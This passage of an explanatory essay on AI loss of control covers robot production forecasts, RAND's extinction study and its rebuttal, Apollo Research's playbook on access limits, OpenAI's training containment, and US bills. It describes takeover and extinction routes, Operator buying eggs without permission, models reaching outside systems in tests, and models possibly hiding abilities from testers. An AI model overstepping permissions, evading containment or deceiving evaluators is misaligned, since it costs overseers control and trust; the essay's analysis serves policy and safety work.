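Lee agrees that more chip factories would be profitable, but doubts that replacing their staff would make them much faster. He expects that the factories have already automated most routine work, leaving people to deal with faults. Training an AI on faults is harder because each kind may be rare. But an AI that watched every chip factory would see far more faults than any one engineer does. Neither Cotra nor Lee claims to know how automated the factories are now, and Cotra would like someone to find out.

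### How many people an AI would still need

AI may need only a few people before it can do without them entirely. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on the work of tens of millions of people. She asked Lee to imagine an AI population that needed only a thousand unskilled workers, wearing cameras and earpieces so the AI could direct them. Lee thought an AI could run a society this way a decade or more before robots could replace everyone, if the people put up with it. But he thought it would take tens of millions of people rather than a thousand.

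Cotra suggested that millions of robots might do nearly all the physical work and leave thousands of people to fill the gaps. Lee objected that the gaps would be in too many places, and that a person in Taiwan cannot do the last 1 per cent of a job in Chile. Someone would have to climb telephone poles, crawl under buildings to connect cables, and be at a particular Chilean mine when its machines get stuck.

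If an AI killed everyone while an essential task still needed people, production would stop, however small a part of the work that task was. Binder argues that if people still have to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, because those whom machines have freed from the other nineteen can all move to that one. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a few tasks that machines can't do would stop economic growth, but it depends on there being people to do them.

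The number of people an AI needs matters even before it reaches zero. An AI that needed tens of millions of people would need the cooperation of whole countries, while one that needed only a few hundred might get by with people it had bribed or threatened. Cotra also expects a period when nobody is sure whether AI has become self-sufficient, because people would still be doing odd jobs throughout the system and it would be unclear how hard they were to replace.

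### How fast factories can build robots

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, estimates how many robots the world made in 2025.

| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | about 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | 2.7 years |
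| Wheeled robots | about 33 million | 3.5 years |

Most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners, so the most common robots would be of little use in a mine or a chip factory.

The supply of precision gears would be the first limit on humanoid production. An electric motor spins fast but weakly, so a gear called a reducer slows the motion and increases the force enough to lift a limb. Denain and Rivière's example humanoid needs six reducers of one kind. The world makes about 3 million of those a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if nobody else buys any. Hands as dexterous as those in Tesla's latest design, which have about 50 motorised parts each, could triple the number of gears a robot needs, or more.

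Production would reach that ceiling after about five doublings:

$$16{,}000 \times 2^5 = 512{,}000$$

Five doublings at six months each take two and a half years, so the world would be making half a million humanoids a year by about mid-2028.

So far growth has nearly kept up. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives the same starting figure. For 2026 the firm counted more than 38,000 shipments in the first nine months, including over 16,000 in the third quarter, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000, compared with the 64,000 that doubling every six months would have given.

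Counts of humanoid robot shipments are rough. In the Global Times, Tao and Zhang (2026), *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, cite a Chinese industry report that put China's shipments alone at more than 40,000 in the first half of the year. That is nearly twice the roughly 22,000 that Counterpoint's figures imply for the whole world.

The pace may not last, partly because it is much easier to go from a few hundred robots to a few thousand than from 500,000 to a million. Demand may also slow. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* finds that more than 60 per cent of the robots went to entertainment, performances, research and the production of training data, and demand for entertainment robots is limited. Li (2026) writes in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1* that manufacturers have shown they can build robots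 in large numbers and now have to show that the robots can work reliably and cheaply. IDC (2026), a market research firm, forecasts shipments of just over 510,000 in 2030, which would also be five doublings from 2025, but at a rate of one a year.

Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. He also said he would watch their cost and how easy they are to repair. The figures for 2026 are weak evidence against his forecast, because most of the robots entertain people or collect data.

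Denain and Rivière also consider a scenario in which robots suddenly become good enough to do most manual work at the end of 2027, and buyers want as many as they can get. New factories would take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries, though Western companies could convert a car plant in six to ten months. They think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible if gear makers expand aggressively, and more than 15 million possible only if things go unusually well.

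If factories made 3 million a year from then on and each robot lasted five years, about 15 million would be at work by the end of 2035. Each could work day and night, so together they might do the work of 45 million people on eight-hour shifts. That is in the range of Cotra's guess about how many people AI now depends on, and the robots would reach it just within her ten years. So the supply of robots does not rule out her forecast. But the calculation assumes that robots become good at almost everything by the end of 2027, that they last for years, and that people keep running the factories until robots can.

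### The industrial explosion

Denain and Rivière leave out what happens when robots build more robots. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) calls the result an *industrial explosion*, by analogy with Good's intelligence explosion. Forethought, a research organisation, expects it to begin later and go more slowly at first, because copying software is quicker than building a factory. It describes three stages and calls its estimates rough:

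1. AI directs human workers, for example by watching through their phones and giving them advice. Better work, better-run companies and more people in manual jobs might together raise physical output about tenfold.
2. Robots replace the workers and build more robots. At first the number of robots might double in about a year.
3. Very small machines take over the building, since small things are quicker to make. The number of machines might eventually double in days or weeks.

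The tenfold figure comes from multiplying a doubling for better workers, a tripling for better companies and a doubling for extra workers. This probably counts some gains twice, since the best companies are better partly because they employ the best workers.

Forethought bases its estimate for the second stage on American manufacturers, whose buildings and machines are worth about twice what they produce in a year. At that rate, factories that made only more factories would take about two years to double. Forethought shortens this to a year or less, mainly because AI might run factories better and keep them working all night. But an appendix to the same article gives an estimate of "a few years", and the most recent doubling in the number of robots worldwide took six. The estimated speed of the third stage is based partly on fruit flies, which can double their numbers in days, and rats, which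 can do so in about six weeks. Epoch AI calls such comparisons weak evidence, because nobody knows whether they apply to machines.

Binder reaches a similar speed for the second stage with better data. He uses American government tables that show what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. He finds that if machines did all the work and the economy reinvested everything it produced, output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. Today's economy grows far more slowly, partly because nobody can manufacture more workers to staff new factories. Even if AI could do any human job, Binder expects the first doubling of the whole economy to take several years, because there would be so few robots at first. His calculation cannot settle their argument because it assumes that machines can replace every worker, which Lee doubts.

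Binder has also worked out how fast the power supply could grow. In *The AI industrial explosion, part 4*, he starts from the *energy payback time*, meaning how long a power source takes to produce as much energy as it took to build. A panel that took 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day pays back its energy in ten days. Today's large solar farms take about a year, largely because their builders design them to last for decades. Binder designs a flimsy system to last only one year. With batteries and power lines 1,000 kilometres long, it would pay back its energy in about 10.4 days. If it put all its energy into building more of itself, and nothing else held it up, its size would double in

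$$\ln 2 \times 10.4\ \text{days} \approx 7\ \text{days}$$

The doubling time rises to about 16 days if we also count the energy and time needed to build the factories. It stays between about ten days and a month across several designs, with generous allowances for transport.

These figures are an upper limit, and real growth could be much slower. The system would need abundant robot labour and a kind of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale. Binder says that complicated products such as chips and robots might hold growth back more than energy does. A machine economy would therefore probably run into the problems that Cotra and Lee argue about before it ran short of sunlight.

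### RAND's extinction study

In May 2025 RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, published a study of whether AI could kill every human being. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team of three tested the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was "conclusively an extinction threat". They expected people to be too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered for AI to kill them all. They considered only whether an AI could succeed and left aside whether it would try.

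They considered three methods:

- Nuclear war would probably leave survivors, even if an AI launched every one of the world's more than 12,000 warheads.
- Engineered pathogens were a plausible way to cause extinction, but the AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.
- Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone. Much more potent greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable, if an AI got industry to release enough of them without anyone stopping it.

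The team used some simple arithmetic to show how hard it is to kill everyone. Even a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave one in 10,000. With a world population of about 8.2 billion, that is

$$8.2\ \text{billion} \times 0.0001 = 820{,}000\ \text{people}$$

Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. But if they were spread evenly, a town of 10,000 would have only one survivor, who might never find the others. Remote communities that the disease never reached would have much better prospects, which is why the team paid so much attention to isolation.

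They concluded that an AI would need to meet four conditions to cause extinction. It would have to:

- adopt extinction as an objective
- control the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants
- persuade people to help it, and hide what it was doing for long enough
- keep going without people to support it.

The last condition is close to Cotra's self-sufficiency, but the reasons for it differ. Cotra argues that an AI that killed the people it depended on would destroy itself too. Vermeer, at RAND, argues that an AI would have to hunt down the survivors after society had collapsed, and could not do so if it had stopped working as well. For that purpose, the AI might only have to outlast the last survivors, rather than expand for ever as Cotra's definition requires.

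The results fit the original hypothesis less well than Vermeer's tone suggests, because two of the three methods might work. The word "conclusively" also made the hypothesis hard to disprove, because any scenario about a future AI is uncertain. According to The Sociable, a technology news site, the study found that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own but could do considerable damage if people gave it access to critical systems and the power to make decisions.

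### The rebuttal

The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that warns the public about such dangers, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It objected that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would choose only from these three methods, and that RAND was in effect trying to predict the plans of something much cleverer than its own researchers. This is a fair criticism of any claim that extinction is nearly impossible, but like Bostrom's warning about his own scenarios, it is very hard to test. A reader of the reply made a similar complaint and asked for at least one concrete example.

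The Observatory's main argument is that an AI could take control first and decide what to do with people later, so it would not have to kill everyone at once. The reply gives the example of Rotterdam, where German bombing killed about 1,150 people in May 1940. The Netherlands, with 9 million inhabitants, then surrendered. On these figures, about one death for every 8,000 people was enough to bring about surrender. Once in control, an AI could take as long as it liked, and could order some people to kill others.

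The example works better as an objection to RAND's arithmetic than as a model of how an AI would win. Germany already had an army inside the Netherlands and could have bombed other cities. The figure of 1,150 also leaves out more than 2,000 Dutch soldiers who died in the fighting. An AI would first have to gain similar physical power, which is RAND's second condition. But the Observatory is right that conquerors seldom need to kill most of the people they conquer. An AI that ruled over people could make them maintain its power stations while it built robots to replace them, so it would not have to be self-sufficient at the start.

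Another objection was that the reply had changed the subject, since RAND had deliberately studied only extinction. The study did leave out the collapse of society and the loss of control over AI. But in his article, Vermeer also argued against shutting down AI development, saying that people care a great deal about its benefits and should not give them up for an uncertain catastrophe. To weigh those benefits against the dangers, he would also have to count the disasters his team chose not to study.

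RAND also left out extinction as a side effect. Vermeer says that none of his scenarios could happen by accident, but an AI might destroy people without aiming to, like the engineer in Hawking's example who floods an anthill. The largest solar power system in Binder's calculations covers all the land on Earth and produces about 6,000 terawatts. The world now uses about 18, so a machine economy would reach that output in a little over eight doublings. If nobody could stop its growth, people would run out of places to grow food well before the last doubling.

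## What the dispute means for preventing loss of control

An AI could escape human control without being able to kill everyone or survive on its own. RAND's extinction study concluded that an AI could wipe people out only if it could keep going without them, but an AI that only stayed out of control could rely on people for physical work. It would need computers, electricity and a network connection, which many companies sell to anyone who pays, and data centre technicians replace failed disks without asking whose programs were on them.

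Even a program with no intelligence can last for years this way. The Conficker worm began spreading among Windows computers in November 2008 and infected millions. Security companies blocked most of the web addresses its makers could use to send it commands, and the makers seem to have abandoned it. About half a million computers still had the worm in 2019 because their owners kept running them and never removed it.

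One of Lee's best arguments against a takeover therefore applies mainly to extinction. In Understanding AI, he wrote that the internet would soon fail without the staff of companies such as Google and Verizon, and that any superintelligence connected to it would fail too. But if people lost control of an AI and stayed alive, those staff would still come to work and keep the AI running. They could also switch it off if they knew where it was, agreed to do so and could manage without it.

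### Two definitions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term "loss of control" for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, defines the term more broadly, as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

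The two definitions differ on a case from early 2025. A journalist asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that could use a web browser, to find the cheapest eggs he could have delivered. Operator bought a dozen for about $31, including delivery and fees, without asking him first, although OpenAI had trained it to ask before buying anything. The *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, discusses the case. Read literally, the Code's definition would cover the purchase, because the journalist could not reliably direct the agent, but the Safety Report's would not, because he could stop using Operator.

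Stix and colleagues doubt that the Code's drafters had anything so minor in mind. The Code classes loss of control as a systemic risk, so it must be able to affect the EU market significantly and spread widely.

The Code's definition requires almost no physical reach. A model on a sealed computer would meet part of it by ignoring its instructions, even if anyone in the room could unplug it. The Safety Report's definition requires more, either that the system can keep operating when people want it to stop or that people depend on it so heavily that stopping it would be ruinous. Neither definition requires the AI to have a robot, a factory or a weapon.

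The 2025 edition of the Safety Report used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues noted that this left it unclear whether the phrase covered cases where recovery was possible but very difficult and expensive. The 2026 edition includes those cases, so people could lose control in the report's sense and later regain it.

Most detailed scenarios are of this recoverable kind. Stix and colleagues found 40 loss-of-control scenarios in 130 publications, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage, which ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion. Four of the 12 ended in human extinction. The other eight were what the playbook calls *bounded* loss of control, in which an AI does great damage but people eventually contain it, perhaps by replacing important servers. Anything that costs less than about $1.4 billion, such as the eggs, is only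 a *deviation*.

These numbers show what writers have imagined, which may be very different from what is likely. The playbook also leaves out scenarios in which people gradually lose influence over society, as too uncertain to cost. It uses a single estimate of economic damage to measure both how severe a disaster is and how hard it is to stop, so its chart cannot distinguish a short catastrophe from a lasting one.

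### Limits on the mind

People who want to prevent loss of control can work on the AI's mind or limit what it can reach. Singularists put most of their hope in the first approach. They want better *alignment*, meaning methods of giving a system goals that agree with people's. Developers also test what their models can do, and some set *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which they promise to add safeguards or reconsider their plans.

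In 2025, one of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. One of Google DeepMind's depended on whether a model had substantially sped up AI progress. Stix and colleagues point out that neither threshold measures how close a model is to causing a loss of control. Researchers do not agree on which abilities a model would need to cause one, or even whether it would have to be able to copy itself. Thresholds also usually cover one ability at a time. A model might fall below the thresholds for hacking and deception but still be dangerous because it was fairly good at both.

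The most detailed public argument of this kind is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026). It claims that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely" in the company's models, but rates it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned in this way. So Anthropic relies more on its models being aligned than on being able to contain a misaligned one.

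Three researchers at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned Anthropic models was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models were not capable enough. They gave less credit to the company's alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

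The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing. Their conclusion is still worrying for anyone who relies on alignment. If the models were safe mainly because their capabilities were limited, they will become less safe as they improve, unless alignment or containment improves too.

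### The Apollo playbook

Stix and colleagues propose working on an AI system's surroundings first, because people can do that today without settling which abilities are dangerous. Their framework covers the system's deployment context, affordances and permissions.

The deployment context includes both where people use a system and what job they give it. An AI that transcribes old documents for an army is far less dangerous than one that helps choose targets, though both are in a military environment. The playbook calls a context high-stakes if a malfunction could do severe harm and events move too fast, or are too complex, for people to stop one failure from causing others. Its examples are critical infrastructure, the military and AI research. It advises people to ask how a failure could spread to connected systems, and to refuse some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever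 the benefits.

Affordances are the resources and opportunities to act that a system has in its surroundings, such as an internet connection or the ability to send email. The playbook advises owners to ask whether the job requires each affordance, and then to consider everything else the system could do with it. For example, an AI that can open cloud computing accounts might use them to get itself more computers.

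Permissions are the actions that people authorise a system to take with its affordances. For example, an AI that can open a social media site might have permission to read posts but not to publish them. The playbook borrows the *principle of least privilege* from computer security, under which a program should have only the permissions its task requires. It also warns that a more advanced system might persuade poorly informed users to give it more affordances and permissions.

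Operator's purchase shows what the framework would change. The agent was doing an ordinary person's online shopping, so the stakes were low and the failure was unlikely to spread. The same mistake would matter much more if the agent were ordering drugs for a hospital.

Operator had more access than its job required. It only had to read prices, but it was working in an account that could also make payments. Its user could have let it search without signing in, though this would have made it less useful, because many shops show the full cost of delivery only to customers who are about to pay. A cleverer agent could truthfully have told him this, which might well have persuaded him to sign in.

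OpenAI wanted Operator to ask permission before it bought anything, but it relied on training the model to do so, and the model spent $31 without asking. A limit outside the model would have worked however the model behaved. For example, the shop could have required a code from the customer's phone for each order, or the bank could have refused payments over $10. This would have taken the user a few seconds, and the agent could not have spent the $31 without his help.

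A company could follow the same steps for an agent that has access to its payroll or its power station. The hard part is considering every action that an affordance makes possible, as the playbook advises, because nobody can list everything a clever program could do with a web browser. The playbook therefore works better for removing access that an agent obviously does not need than for making necessary access safe.

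### Infrastructure, weapons and robots

Lee would apply similar limits to the physical world as a whole. In Understanding AI he cites Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, who wants computers that run safety-critical equipment to be *air-gapped*. These computers would be on a separate network, with no connection to the internet, controlled by people who work on the site. An attacker would then need somebody to carry something in, and an AI elsewhere could not keep adjusting its attack. Attacks would still be possible, since Stuxnet crossed such a gap.

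He also wants people to keep control of drones and other weapons. He welcomed the American military's public commitment in 2022 not to put AI in control of nuclear weapons, and hoped other nuclear powers would do the same. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, jointly affirmed that humans should control decisions to use such weapons. Such promises are hard for outsiders to verify.

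Self-driving cars are a harder case, because they become more useful as people let them do more. Lee suggests giving passengers a way to take the wheel. If engineers cannot make the cars secure against hackers, he thinks societies may want to limit how many are on the road. He argues that most of his precautions are worth taking even if no AI ever turns on people, since terrorists and foreign governments will attack the same systems.

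In the RAND paper *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) consider what would happen if general AI could use the world's robots as its bodies. They warn that a single software update could put millions of robots under the control of a hostile state or an AI that has escaped control. In their worst case, hijacked robots and vehicles attack fuel tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, where about a million people live or work, and disrupt a third of American container shipping.

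They picture the defences as a pyramid. At its base, engineers design robots to be safe and to fail gently. The middle layer is security against tampering and hacking. The top layer consists of laws, including liability for manufacturers and bans on the most dangerous combinations of abilities. The paper offers some sample rules for discussion:

- Robots would have narrow AI in their controllers instead of general AI.
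- They would accept wireless signals only from authorised people or systems.
- They would receive software updates only by cable, while standing at an approved charging station.
- Their speed, grip and range of movement would be no greater than the job required.
- They would obey radio signals that told them to keep away from places such as oil refineries.

Vermeer and colleagues extend *least functionality*, a rule from computer security, to robot bodies. If a robot does not need arms, its makers should not give it any, because a hacked robot vacuum cleaner can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid. They worry most about robots that would combine free movement, skilled hands and an onboard computer powerful enough to run a general AI.

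Companies have already moved in the opposite direction from the first rule. General language models such as GPT-6.2 Astra can now control robot arms, and humanoids are selling fast because people hope that one machine will do many jobs. The paper's aims also conflict somewhat. A robot without a powerful onboard computer is safer because it cannot carry on by itself when someone cuts its connection. But to do anything clever, it has to take orders from a computer elsewhere, and hackers can get in through that connection.

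Vermeer and colleagues admit that most of these restrictions, if not all, would have an economic cost. They want governments to set up the necessary institutions now, while designs are still cheap to change. That is sensible if robots are the main danger. But restrictions on robots would do more to prevent an AI from becoming self-sufficient than to prevent loss of control, which requires no robots. Giving every humanoid robot weak hands would not affect an AI running on rented servers. To stop it, people would also have to guard computers, passwords and bank accounts.

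### What OpenAI restricts

In 2026 several AI models reached outside systems from environments that their developers or testers had expected to limit them, as in the AISI test. In October OpenAI announced that it would stop giving its most advanced models internet access during training, according to Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026).

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. During research, the main safeguard is containment. Monitoring software automatically stops the job if it detects that a model has reached the internet, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports. Staff can also order a halt, which stops the model's output within 35 seconds.

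The protection that 35 seconds gives depends on what the model is trying to send. A connection of one gigabit per second can carry about 4.4 gigabytes in that time, less than 1 per cent of the files that make up DeepSeek's R1. A model of that size could not copy itself out, but it could easily send a stolen password or a short program. The 35 seconds also start only when someone gives the order. AISI's staff took about three days to notice what Mythos 5 was doing, so monitoring probably matters more than the switch.

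OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI hopes these documents will eventually become *safety cases*, the detailed arguments about risk that the aviation and nuclear industries use. It concedes that making them as rigorous for AI will be hard, because each new level of ability brings unplanned complications.

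OpenAI's ban on internet access applies during training. Customers buy agents largely because the agents can use the internet, so OpenAI has to restore much of that access when it releases them. Safety then depends more on the model's training, OpenAI's monitoring and how carefully each customer grants access.

### Bills in the US Congress

American lawmakers have mostly proposed limits on the models themselves. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals that were before Congress or in draft in early December: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones. An article in Reason, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), covers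 a more drastic bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which, like the other three proposals, is not law.

| Proposal | Limits on the mind | Limits on reach |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | The government could block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Evaluations | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
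| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | The government could block a dangerous model, and developers would be liable for unintended actions against other people |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A ban on superintelligent AI and on systems with listed "precursor" traits, and a pause in advanced development | No direct limit |

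The entries in the last column mostly concern whether a developer may release a model. None of the proposals, as described, is mainly about which machinery, accounts or laboratories people may connect to a model after release. Physicalists would probably find this odd, since the same model poses very different dangers in a school and in a control room. But other laws already regulate power stations and weapons, and Congress could add rules about AI to those.

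Casar has also called for a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. This combines both approaches, because it would restrict one way a model can be deployed so that later models don't become too capable. The playbook lists AI research as a high-stakes context because of a similar worry.

Liability under the SAFE AI Act would make developers pay for damage their models caused, which would give them a reason to improve a model's goals or restrict its access, whichever was cheaper. But liability can only work for harms small enough for a company to pay for, and a developer cannot compensate anyone for a permanent loss of control over humanity's future.

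### Why access limits wear away

An owner who gives an AI more access usually keeps the profit but bears only part of the risk. Suppose connecting an agent to some equipment saves a company $5,000 a year and carries a one-in-100,000 yearly chance of a disaster that costs $1 billion. The expected loss is $10,000 a year, so society would be better off without the connection. But if the company would have to pay only a tenth of the damage, its own expected loss is $1,000 a year, so it will connect the agent. If 100,000 companies do the same, together they save $500 million a year and cause an average of one billion-dollar disaster a year.

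Stix and colleagues expect this kind of pressure to defeat their framework in the long run. As AI improves, companies and governments will gain more by using it in risky settings and giving it wider permissions. They predict that society will eventually reach a "state of vulnerability", in which some AI has, or could get, enough ability and access to cause a loss of control. After that, a misaligned goal or an ordinary malfunction would be enough to trigger one.

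The playbook argues that most paths from there eventually lead to loss of control, but it gives no probabilities, and "eventually" could be a long time. By Sotos's arithmetic, a risk of 1 per cent a year would give people an even chance of avoiding it for about 69 years, and a risk of 0.1 per cent a year would give them the same chance for nearly 700 years. Much could change in either period. Still, the argument is a good reason not to set up access limits once and then forget them.

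A public argument about Anthropic illustrates the pressure. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists complaints by the company's critic Nathan Calvin. One is that Claude now leads 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI development tasks, which places it in one of the playbook's high-stakes contexts. Another is that Anthropic has dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it cannot show that the risks are acceptable. Calvin also objects that the company's supplementary safety rules contain no binding provisions on how it uses models internally.

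In a long reply, according to Mowshowitz, Amodei treats Claude's share of development work as ordinary business and defends the changes to the rules as necessary for flexibility. He also lists costly steps Anthropic has taken for safety, including delaying the release of Mythos and blocking many biological uses of its models. These sacrifices show that profit is not the company's only consideration. But if a company founded to make AI safe treats handing AI development to an AI as ordinary business, less cautious companies are unlikely to refrain from doing the same.

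Access limits can also tighten, as they did at OpenAI after the incidents of 2026. Accidents often lead to stricter rules. This works well when people survive and notice the accident, but much less well when a system becomes hard to remove before anyone realises it is there.

Anyone can download DeepSeek's R1 and decide what to connect it to, so DeepSeek cannot make the people who run it follow least privilege. For models like this, access limits have to come from the banks, laboratories and power companies that the model might try to use. This is a strong argument for Lee's approach, because a bank can refuse a suspicious payment no matter who made the model behind it.

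### Why capability limits are hard to apply

A threshold is useful only if people can tell when a model has crossed it. Before Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on what it could do, but the model did too well for the tasks to provide one. METR still judged it unlikely that Mythos 5 could fully automate research projects that last several weeks, partly because it sometimes misread subtle instructions and made poor choices in open-ended work.

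In November METR published another review, of the AI research section of Anthropic's August report. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If specialists with access to private data cannot be sure afterwards whether a model crossed it, a regulator could not easily have stopped the model at the time.

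Outsiders have even less evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other companies develop AI faster. That may be a good reason, but the public still has to take much of the assessment on trust.

The model being tested may distort the results. Anthropic lists limitations of its own argument, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes and may have stronger hidden abilities.

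Capability also depends partly on reach. Stix and colleagues note that how fully a system can use its abilities depends on the tools and access people give it. A test without tools or internet access may therefore make a model look weaker than it would be in use. AISI's July test avoided that problem by using the open internet, but it exposed outsiders to the agents. A sealed test avoids that danger, but testers then have to build convincing imitations of the outside world or accept less reliable measurements.

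### Combining the limits

The two kinds of limit fail for different reasons, which is an argument for using both. If each stopped nine out of ten dangerous episodes and their failures were independent, only one in a hundred would get past both. But the failures would probably not be independent, because a more intelligent system would be better both at hiding its abilities from testers and at persuading people to give it access. Access limits that do not depend on anyone's judgement, such as a missing cable, are more likely to hold than those that an employee can waive.

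People can also make it easier to take back control. Under the Safety Report's definition, a system that people can easily replace is not out of control for long, however badly it behaves. Stix and colleagues recommend emergency plans that are easy to carry out. Such a plan might rely on manual backups, like the switches that ended Ukraine's 2015 blackout.

This kind of protection would help even if an AI never resisted anyone but people had come to rely on it too much. It would also help after an ordinary software failure. But a company has to pay workers to stay practised at jobs that a machine normally does, and that spending looks wasteful in a year without an emergency.
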